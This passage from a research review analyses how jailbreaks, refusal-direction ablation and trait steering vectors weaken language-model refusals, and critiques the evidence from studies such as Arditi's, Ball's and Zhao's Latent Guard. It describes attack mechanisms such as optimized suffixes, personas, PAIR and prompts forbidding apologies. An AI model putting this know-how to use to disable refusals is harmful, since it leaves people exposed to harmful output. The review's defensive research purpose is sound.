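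*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful compliance instead. In the first version, steering in a random direction raised it from 0% to between 2% and 27%. A later version gives a range of 1% to 13% and reports that steering with harmless features from a sparse autoencoder has about the same effect. Even the higher range is well below the effect of ablating the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B, which raised unsafe replies from 3% to 85%. The interventions differed, so the comparison is rough, but general disruption is unlikely to explain most of what Arditi and colleagues found.

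Induced refusal is less open to the objection that the intervention simply damaged the model. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from refusing, but few would make it refuse a harmless request by politely explaining that yoga is dangerous. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, intervening on random features reduced refusal, while intervening on the feature that the researchers had selected for refusal increased it on unsafe prompts.

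The effect of steering also depends on its strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified language model in which every concept has its own set of tokens. As steering towards a concept gets stronger, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the concept peak earlier, so there can be a range of strengths at which steering works before the output collapses onto a few tokens. Experiments on 11 language models supported these predictions. A direction that seems to have no effect at one strength may work at another, so a comparison with random vectors is more convincing if it covers several strengths.

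### Steering for unrelated traits

Developers may steer a deployed model for reasons unrelated to refusal, but several 2026 audits found that this can weaken its safety training. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering with vectors learned only from benign data made jailbreaks succeed more often. The vectors were meant to make a model more compliant or better at following a format. Steering made the model more likely to open its reply with agreement or the requested structure, and so less likely to begin with a refusal. It also moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless prompts.

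Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for a geometric cause. They computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, using multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the chosen answer. They added each vector at several positive and negative strengths to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A language model judged the replies to 100 harmful requests, both plain and combined with simple attacks. One attack told the tested model to begin its reply with a set sentence, and the other forbade apologies and refusals.

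On plain requests, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 points. Under the simple attacks the changes were larger, with rises of up to 57 points and falls of up to 50. The meaning of a trait was a poor predictor of whether the rate would rise or fall. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised it, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered it.

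A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success better than its meaning did. Li and colleagues computed the cosine between each steering vector and the refusal direction, and compared it with how steeply the success rate changed as they increased the steering strength. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction made attacks more successful. The cosine accounted for at least 85% of the variation in steepness between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. These figures come from the attack with a set opening sentence, which Li and colleagues chose because it showed the clearest effect.

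The slope of this relationship was also steeper in larger Qwen models, and Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But the slope also depends on the length of the steering vectors. Activations in some larger models are longer, so a fixed multiplier may have pushed those models further.

To test for causation, Li and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding the vector. If that component caused the damage, removing it should have eliminated most of the change in the success rate. Instead, the average change shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B under the attack with a set opening, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

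A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction can correlate strongly with the success rate even if it has only a weak causal effect. Suppose the overlap changes the success rate by *c*, and another component changes it by 4*c*. If that component always grows in proportion to the overlap, then overlap perfectly predicts the total effect of 5*c*, but removing the overlap reduces that effect by only a fifth. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on other directions too, or that later layers may rebuild a refusal-related change from what remains of the vector.

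Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, then searched for a direction that accounts for more of the damage. They trained a single direction so that removing it from a steering vector would restore the model's refusals on harmful prompts, preserve the intended trait, and avoid extra refusals on harmless prompts. The table shows the average attack success rate over three traits and seven conditions (six attacks and one with plain requests).

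| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid about 13% of the increase in Qwen2.5-7B, 45% in Qwen2.5-14B and 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the trained direction undid nearly all of the increase in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered the rate in both Qwen models to below its level without steering. Li and Kasneci conclude that the component that harms safety can be separated from the one that produces the trait.

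However, Li and Kasneci's training objective also rewarded refusing more than the unsteered model does, so the corrected vector may be adding protection as well as losing a harmful component. When they dropped the limits on side effects for one trait in Llama-3.1-8B, false refusals rose by 50 points.

Llama-3.1-8B also behaved in a way that overlap alone does not predict. If adding a vector weakens refusal by lowering the component along the refusal direction, subtracting the vector should strengthen refusal. The Qwen models roughly followed this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at a strength of +1.5 raised the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that searches automatically for effective prompts, by 29.9 points, and steering at −1.5 raised it by 23.6. An increase in both directions looks more like the effect of random vectors.

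Li and colleagues' earlier measure would largely miss such damage, because it subtracts the success rate at −1.5 from the rate at +1.5 and divides by 3. Here it would give only about 2 points per unit of strength.

### Why control does not identify the mechanism

The evidence for separation comes from comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and interventions add nothing to it. Interventions do give strong evidence for control. In the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, changing one component of the activations was enough to switch refusal off for most plain harmful requests and on for harmless ones. Refusal can still depend on other things, such as the system prompt in Llama-2.

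Showing that *r̂* controls refusal does not show how real jailbreaks work, because refusal may depend on several conditions at once. Suppose a model refuses only when the projection onto *r̂* is above 2 and the third entry of the activation is positive. The request at (2, 4, 7) meets both conditions. Ablation lowers the projection to 0, and the model complies. A jailbreak that moved the activation to (2, 4, −7) would also make the model comply, but the projection would still be 4.4. An experimenter who had tried only ablation would be right that *r̂* controls refusal, but wrong to infer that this jailbreak works by lowering the projection.

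Researchers have to take measurements during a jailbreak to find out which condition it breaks. Arditi and colleagues began with one optimized suffix in their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, and found that it suppressed the refusal direction.

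## Checking whether working jailbreak prompts move the model along the direction

Arditi and colleagues chose an optimized suffix that made Qwen 1.8B comply with many different requests, then measured its effect on 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses. They ran each instruction unchanged, with the optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Each time, they computed the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt. The similarity was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with a random suffix, but with the optimized suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

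The random suffix is an important control because any added text changes the activation at the end of a prompt. Random text left the cosine high, so the drop in cosine must come from something particular to the optimized suffix.

To find out how the suffix lowers the cosine, Arditi and colleagues looked at attention heads, the units within an attention step that each gather information from earlier tokens. They projected every head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that added most to it on harmful instructions. With the optimized suffix, these heads added much less, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix.

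A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to the suffix leaves less for the request. Suppose the request's tokens would contribute 5 along the refusal direction if they received all of a head's attention, and the suffix's tokens would contribute 0. A head that gives the request 80% of its attention adds 4, and one that gives it 20% adds only 1. In the second case, the head contributes little to refusal even though the request is still in the prompt.

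The study used 128 instructions but only one suffix and one small model, a limit that Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. It shows how consistently this suffix suppresses the direction, but it doesn't show whether other suffixes do the same. Arditi and colleagues also contrast their result with that of Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, which may be a separate signal from refusal.

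### Vectors for many kinds of jailbreak

Ball and colleagues compared far more attacks, combining 25 jailbreak types with 352 harmful requests. They tested four chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The jailbreaks included personas, style rules, translation into Italian, requests split into pieces, and optimized suffixes, but not multi-turn attacks. They released the study in 2024 and published it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2026.

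For each jailbreak type that worked often enough (12 to 14 per model), they computed a jailbreak vector by taking the mean activation on requests with the jailbreak and subtracting the mean on the same requests without it. They used activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. Because each request appears in both versions, its topic largely cancels out, and the vector captures what the jailbreak adds on average.

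The vectors for different jailbreak types all had positive cosines with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have cosines near 0. The cosines would be 0.5 if every vector were the sum of a part common to all types and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts at right angles. But the common part may have little to do with refusal. Nearly every jailbreak prompt is longer than the plain request and contains extra instructions, and this alone could make the vectors similar.

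Ball and colleagues therefore tested the vectors' effects. For each jailbreak type, they took 20 successful prompts that they had not used to build that type's vector, and subtracted every type's vector, one at a time, at every token. They also added each vector to 70 plain harmful requests. They used a random vector of the same length as a control. The table gives the range across jailbreak vectors.

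| Model | Attacks still working after subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a random vector | Plain requests answered after adding a jailbreak vector | After adding a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% | 34–83% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% | 43–89% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61% | 27–93% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% | 41–69% | 19% |

The subtraction test used only attacks that had worked, so disturbing the model could lower the success rate but not raise it. Subtracting a random vector stopped between 29% and 43% of attacks, so that much of the reduction can be explained without a special direction. In Vicuna 7B, the least effective jailbreak vector stopped 86% of attacks and the random vector stopped 43%, so disturbance could account for about half of the jailbreak vector's effect.

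Counting stopped attacks also makes the random vector look better than it was. The random vector cut the success rate of one persona attack on Qwen1.5 14B to 30%, but largely by making replies break off after a few words. Subtracting a jailbreak vector usually produced a direct refusal.

The random control does not rule out another explanation. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. If jailbreak vectors point partly away from that direction, subtracting one adds some of it back, and the model may then refuse regardless of the prompt's content or the type of attack. This would explain why the vector from one type of jailbreak stops so many other types. Subtracting the same vectors on harmless requests would show whether the model starts refusing those too.

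The addition test is more convincing, since random damage seldom makes a model give a harmful answer. Each jailbreak vector must therefore contain something that can produce compliance without the jailbreak's text. But a vector's effect did not match that of the prompts it came from. One type of jailbreak hid the request among several poetry and prose exercises. In Qwen1.5 14B, the prompt succeeded on 30% of requests and its vector on 84%. A persona attack on Vicuna 13B succeeded on 97% as a prompt but only 50% as a vector. The average shift in one layer therefore leaves out much of what determines whether a prompt works.

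Ball and colleagues also tested whether what the vectors have in common is a drop in perceived harmfulness. They built a harmfulness vector from harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording, so the two sets differed less in style. Successful jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity with this vector most in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B.

The jailbreak types that hid requests among other writing tasks caused the largest drops but did not have the highest success rates. One persona attack on Qwen1.5 14B caused a smaller drop and succeeded on 97% of requests. Because the size of the drop did not clearly correspond to success, Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness may not be the only way for a jailbreak to work. They describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

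### A stricter version of the check

Ball and colleagues measured the drop in harmfulness only in successful jailbreaks. Suppose a persona prompt lowers the projection onto the refusal direction from 5 to an average of 2 when it succeeds. If it also lowers the projection to 2 when it fails, the drop is an effect of the persona and cannot explain why some attempts work. If the projection averages 4 in failed attempts, the larger drop in successful ones may help explain why they work.

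The successes and failures should come from the same attack, because different attacks change the prompt in many other ways. They should also start from similar requests, because a request that starts close to the point where the model stops refusing needs only a small shift. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* treats a request's alignment with the refusal direction as a possible predictor of success, separate from how far the suffix moves it.

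Researchers need separate controls for prompt length and format. For optimized suffixes, a random suffix works. For readable attacks, researchers can place a harmless request in the same template, or keep the template and reverse the instruction that makes the attack succeed. Ball and colleagues' collection contains a few prompts of the second kind, including a version of one attack that permits apologies where the original forbids them. They left it out of the vector analysis, which covered only effective attacks, but a vector built from it would show how much of the similarity between attack types comes from format. Reporting projections would also help, because the cosines that both Arditi and colleagues and Ball and colleagues report can fall just because the activation grows in other directions.

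The last step is to shift the projection by the amount the attack changed it. Suppose the projection is 4.8 for a plain request and 1.2 under attack. Adding 3.6 along the refusal direction during the attack restores the original value. If the model then refuses, and adding a random vector of length 3.6 does not have the same effect, the drop was necessary for the attack to work. Raising the projection far above 4.8 would be a poor test, because a large enough increase could force a refusal whatever the attack had done. Researchers can also subtract 3.6 along the same direction while the model processes the plain request. If the model complies, the drop is enough to cause compliance without the attack's other effects.

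All of this assumes that the refusal direction is accurate. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that transfer between models, recomputed a refusal direction for Llama-3 8B under 11 conditions. Repeating the procedure with different random seeds gave cosines of about 0.995. When only the number of prompts, the number of refusal templates or the wording of the templates changed, the cosine with the original direction stayed at 0.94 or above. The lowest cosine between any two versions was 0.85, which occurred only when the templates were both fewer and reworded.

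These results are stable, but a cosine of 0.94 still corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees. With an error of that size, a movement of 10 at right angles to the correct direction could appear as a movement of 3.4 along the estimated one. Attacks cause large movements in many directions, so the measurement is worth repeating with several estimates of the direction.

### Heads that favour refusal or agreement

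He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, studied seven attacks on five models: Llama-2 and Vicuna at 7B and 13B, and Llama-3 8B. They scored each attention head by how strongly its output favoured an apologetic word over an agreeing one. In Llama-2 7B, where the words were "Sorry" and "Sure", one head contributed most to refusing harmful requests and another to agreeing to safe ones.

The table gives the activity of these two heads in Llama-2 7B. He and colleagues scaled each head's score so that 1 is its normal level, measured on harmful requests for the refusal head and on safe requests for the agreement head.

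| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting inside another task (ReNeLLM) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Code completion (CodeChameleon) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Mutated templates (GPTFuzzer) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
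| Automatically evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |

He and colleagues found that optimized suffixes and PAIR strengthened the agreement head of Llama-2 7B but left the refusal head at its normal level. GPTFuzzer did nearly the opposite. These results do not support their conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head. Chua and colleagues also found that PAIR left the refusal direction active in a different Llama model.

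The suffix result also differs from what Arditi and colleagues found in Qwen 1.8B, where the heads that write to the refusal direction became much less active. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models and measures. In the four other models that He and colleagues tested, suffixes also had a modest effect, lowering the refusal head's score to between 0.73 and 0.99. The strong suppression in Qwen 1.8B may therefore not be typical.

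He and colleagues also trained probes to tell harmful requests from safe ones, and applied them to the jailbreak prompts. In Llama-2 7B, the probes classified most attacks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. But the probes became reliable on ordinary prompts only after about the tenth layer, so the early result is weak evidence. In the last ten or so layers, the probes still classified the nested fiction, code completion and ReNeLLM attacks as safe, but classified PAIR and AutoDAN as harmful.

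The probe's estimate that a jailbreak was safe correlated with the combined change in the two heads, at 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. Some of this correlation may come from the method, because He and colleagues used the probes' directions to choose the words for scoring the heads. The correlation is also between two internal measurements, so it does not show whether either one separates successful attempts from failed ones.

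In some successful jailbreaks, the model's reply began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active for the first few words of the reply and then became inactive. A researcher who measured at the last token of the prompt would find an intact refusal signal and might wrongly conclude that the attack works in some unrelated way.

### Moving gradually from a request to its jailbreak

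In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) examined the path between a plain request and the finished jailbreak, as well as the two prompts themselves. They worked with embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They lined up the two prompts, filled the gaps with zeros, and moved in a straight line from one set of embeddings to the other. The points in between do not correspond to any real text, but the model can still process them.

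At each point, Chen and colleagues computed the gradient *g* of a score for answering rather than refusing, which is the direction in which changing the embeddings raises the score fastest. They then removed the component of *g* along *u*, a direction meant to capture the request's harmful meaning, and called the remainder a refusal-escape direction. A small movement along it should make the model more likely to answer without changing how it interprets the harmful request.

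Chen and colleagues applied this method to five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and five attacks, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each pairing of model and attack. Many of the paths produced a harmful answer within their first 5%. Across models and attacks, refusal-escape directions accounted for most of the local movement towards answering. They infer that models have routes to compliance that bypass their interpretation of harm.

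Much of this result follows from how they defined *u*. They set it to the direction of the gradient at the plain request, so the remainder there is zero. A jailbreak usually adds tokens, and *u* is zero at the added positions. Any effect the added tokens have on the score therefore counts as escape, even if the tokens work by making the request seem harmless.

Each pair of prompts also has its own directions, so the study cannot show that different attacks move the model the same way. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to compare successful jailbreaks with both failed attempts and harmless changes to prompts, and to check whether suppressing the directions makes attacks fail.

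### Transfer between models with similar representations

If jailbreaks exploit the way a model represents its input, they should transfer best between models with similar representations. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), using 20 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A prompt's strength on one model was the average score of its ten replies. The prompt succeeded on another model if at least one reply there scored 0.5 or higher.

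Activations from different models may have different numbers of entries, so Angell and colleagues could not compare them directly by cosine. They took 10,000 harmless instructions and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each one in each model's activation space. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If 50 of each instruction's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the models share 50 of 150 links per instruction, and their similarity is 0.33. Rotating or rescaling either model's activation space does not affect this measure. Using only harmless instructions keeps it largely independent of refusal.

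For every pair, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a random prompt that failed. Pairs with high similarity never had low scores. Some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, so similarity seems sufficient for good prediction but not necessary.

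The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. However, only six models are that large, giving 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are 70B Llama models. Models from one family may share training data and safety training as well as representations, and any of these could help a jailbreak transfer between them.

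To test for causation, Angell and colleagues made models more similar through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's replies. They used three teacher-student pairs from different families. They trained each student on its teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, but on none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests. To preserve the student's safety training, they also included 5,120 of its own refusals. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

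After distillation, the prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher than those that had been strong before distillation. The teacher and the 10,329 prompts had not changed, so this improvement came entirely from which prompts counted as strong. New suffixes optimized against the distilled students also transferred better than suffixes optimized against the original ones.

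This is better evidence than the correlation, but distillation changes what a student writes as well as how it represents prompts. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but the gains in transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity in only one layer. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the models' representations, not just gaps in safety training. The results fit that view but do not identify the flaw. Because the similarity measure was built from harmless instructions, it also cannot show that transferred jailbreaks lower the projection onto a refusal direction.

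*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests more directly whether models share a refusal direction. It maps the direction from one model into another's activation space and removes it there. In three pairs of models, with the direction mapped each way, this raised attack success much as removing the target model's own direction did. Removing a direction mapped from Mamba, which does not use attention, into Mistral gave 60% attack success, compared with 27% for a random control.

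The effect in Mistral had looked non-specific when the control was an ordinary random direction mapped in the same way. The 27% comes from a different control, an orthogonalized random direction, which should have no overlap with the refusal direction. The experiment shows that control over refusal can carry over between quite different models. But it edits activations directly, so it doesn't show whether a jailbreak prompt that works on both models lowers activation along the refusal direction in each. That still has to be measured during the attack.

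## Telling a suppressed refusal from a suppressed sense of harm

Studies disagree about whether a model still represents a request as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, found that it does. They used 64 harmful instructions from the standard test set AdvBench and 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, to extract a direction in Vicuna 13B that distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Vicuna refused 99% of plain harmful instructions, 65% when also told to open its reply with an agreeing phrase, and 16% with an optimized suffix. The direction's accuracy stayed above 90% under both jailbreaks.

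Later measurements seem to contradict this, but all of the results could be correct because the studies measured different things. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed the refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B, and Ball and colleagues found a weaker harmfulness signal in successful jailbreaks.

### How the measurements can disagree

Accuracy measures how well a direction separates two groups, but not how high either group scores. Suppose harmful instructions score 5 along a direction, harmless ones score 1, and a suffix lowers both scores by 3. The harmful instructions now score 2 and the harmless ones −2, so the direction still separates them perfectly. But a harmful instruction with the suffix scores closer to a harmless one without it than to a harmful one without it. The signal would therefore appear to survive in a study that adds the suffix to both groups, but to fall in a study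 that compares prompts with and without the suffix.

The results also depend on the token at which researchers read the activation. Zhao and colleagues argue that the last marker token, where many studies measure, mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. A jailbreak prompt may resemble a harmless prompt at that token only because the model is about to answer both. But token position cannot explain every disagreement, since Ball and colleagues read activations at the last token of the instruction and still found a drop.

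A third source of disagreement is the contrast set, the harmful and harmless prompts researchers use to compute the direction. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but between 0% and 43% accurate on harmful requests from two other datasets.

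Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the harmless requests correctly. Much of what the probes detected was therefore the typical phrasing of harmful test prompts.

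A direction that tracks phrasing could also pass Zou and colleagues' test. A suffix leaves the original request in place, so an AdvBench command would still look different from a ShareGPT message even if the model no longer represented the command as harmful. However, Wang and colleagues do not show that models lack a representation of harm, because a probe may learn an easy cue and ignore a better one. Part of the probes' collapse on new datasets could also come from a badly placed threshold.

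Zou and colleagues also have some evidence from an intervention that strengthened the harmfulness signal according to how much was already present in each instruction. Vicuna then refused 83% of harmful instructions with the suffix and still followed 92% of harmless ones. But adding the harmfulness vector to every instruction, regardless of its existing signal, gave nearly the same rates, 81% and 92%. The recovery therefore does not depend much on a surviving signal along this direction. Still, adding the same vector to every instruction made Vicuna refuse most harmful instructions and few harmless ones, so something in its activations must still have distinguished them.

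### Two directions with opposite effects

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues first deleted the marker tokens after the instruction. Refusal rates on plain harmful requests fell from nearly 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2, 58.9% for Llama-3 and 81.3% for Qwen2. This suggests that part of the refusal signal forms at the markers, after the model has processed the whole request.

To find out what each token position represents, the researchers took activations from instructions that the models handled wrongly and compared them with the average activations of refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones. Accepted harmful instructions were closer to the refused harmful group at the last token of the instruction, but closer to the accepted harmless group at the last marker token. Refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. In Llama-2, the grouping by refusal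 appeared only in later layers.

The harmfulness direction is the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions at the last token of the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference in means between refused and accepted instructions at the last marker token. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless instructions could make a model refuse them. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

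Since both directions can cause refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. A stronger harmfulness signal should therefore produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should still produce "No".

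For harmless instructions, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses the request, while the refusal direction mostly affects the form of its reply.

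Zhao and colleagues did not add the two directions to the same tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all the input tokens, including the markers just before the answer. The refusal direction could therefore have made the word "No" more likely without affecting anything earlier. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original instruction. The test is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents.

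Harmfulness may also not be a single direction. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of risk. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. To test whether a direction from one category works on another, they subtracted different directions from harmful requests involving hate, harassment and violence in the question task. That category's own direction changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases, the direction for political campaigning in only 32%, and the average direction over all categories in 52%. An attack could therefore suppress harmfulness in one category without much effect on the average direction.

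### Which jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal in place

Zhao and colleagues used these measurements to study successful jailbreaks. At each layer, they subtracted the activation's cosine with the harmless average from its cosine with the harmful average, then averaged the differences over layers to get a harmfulness score. A positive score means the request looks more like a harmful one than a harmless one. If the harmful cosine were 0.7 and the harmless cosine 0.5 at every layer, the score would be 0.2. They computed a refusal score the same way at the last marker token.

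Optimized suffixes and adversarial templates, including personas, generally made the refusal score negative but often left the harmfulness score positive. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from this signal. It flags a request when the harmfulness score is positive, so its accuracy on successful jailbreaks is the share in which the score stayed positive, which shows how often each case happened. They computed its averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to detect unsafe text. Each cell below gives Latent Guard's accuracy, then Llama Guard 3's.

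| Prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful suffixes | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Successful persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Successful templates | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Plain harmful requests that the model accepted | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

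The signal survived nearly all successful suffix attacks, which agrees with Zou and colleagues' result and with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix suppresses refusal. But it did not survive 58% of the persuasion attacks on Llama-2 or 46% of the template attacks on Qwen2, so the effect of a type of attack depends on the model.

Latent Guard needs almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, but it did worse on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Qwen2 version caught 34.0% of unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. On a content moderation test set, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from that set, such as 50 for sexual content, it caught 83% to 95%.

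The Llama-2 version caught at least 79% in every category without extra examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 represents different kinds of harm more similarly. But this version flagged about 65% of the safe messages in ToxicChat, so it may simply flag too many messages. Like the probes Wang and colleagues studied, Latent Guard may depend partly on the phrasing of its examples.

### Harmfulness and refusal in the prompt and the reply

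Both Zhao and colleagues and Zou and colleagues looked for harmfulness in the prompt. Chua and colleagues also looked for it in the reply. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful, harmless and refusing replies, and computed two more directions:

*response harmfulness* = (mean for harmful replies) − (mean for harmless replies),

*response refusal* = (mean for refusals) − (mean for harmful replies).

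In the prompt, at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, personas suppressed only refusal, PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed only harmfulness, and code prompts suppressed both. Measurements at other layers support this. The cosine with the harmfulness direction was negative for PAIR's requests in nearly every layer, so they looked even less harmful than ordinary harmless requests. For code prompts, the cosine stayed near zero in all layers.

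The harmfulness signal returned once the model began its reply. Replies to persona and PAIR prompts activated both response directions about as strongly as the comparison group of harmful prompts did. Replies to code prompts activated them less, but still differed from harmless replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it writes it, too late to change its response.

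The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The activations at each token of a reply reflect the words already written, so a harmful reply would look harmful even if the prompt had not. Chua and colleagues also plotted each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signal's return look stronger than an average over the reply would. The high refusal signal is also puzzling, because a model giving a harmful answer should score low on a direction defined as refusals minus harmful replies. Intervening on the response directions could test whether the late signal has any effect.

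### Layers where the directions merge

Harmfulness and refusal are easier to tell apart in some layers than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between their prompt directions peaks around layer 12 and drops between layers 20 and 28. Where the directions are nearly parallel, an attack on one will look like an attack on both. Moving an activation by −3 along the refusal direction lowers its harmfulness projection by 2.7 if the cosine is 0.9, but by only 0.3 if the cosine is 0.1.

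The two response directions merge only partially at layer 12, where their cosine is 0.45 (an angle of about 63 degrees), although Chua and colleagues describe all four directions as sharing a single axis there. At layer 27, the cosine between the two response directions is 0.27.

Choosing a late layer has a drawback, because PAIR may leave the refusal direction active there and still weaken the earlier signal that controls whether the model refuses. Layer 27 of 32 falls in the last fifth of the model, which Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search.

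The pattern also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the prompt directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers, without Llama's peak. The response directions have a cosine of 0.69 at layer 27, so they are harder to tell apart than in Llama. Persona and PAIR prompts both have moderate to high projections on harmfulness and refusal, and only code prompts look harmless. Chua and colleagues also state that PAIR makes the harmfulness signal negative in both models, which is hard to reconcile with its projections in Qwen, although this second description uses cosines. The three clear patterns are therefore best supported in Llama.

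### Training the two directions together

If some attacks work by suppressing one signal and leaving the other, training a model to activate both on harmful requests might stop them. This is the aim of HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), Chua and colleagues' fine-tuning method. For each harmful prompt, the training loss includes

max(0, 0.5 − *h*) + max(0, 0.5 − *f*),

where *h* is the activation's cosine with the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, and *f* is its cosine with the refusal direction at the last marker token. If *h* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training pushes refusal up. For harmless prompts, the loss penalizes positive cosines instead. A matching loss applies to the reply, and two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to preserve its behaviour on harmless ones.

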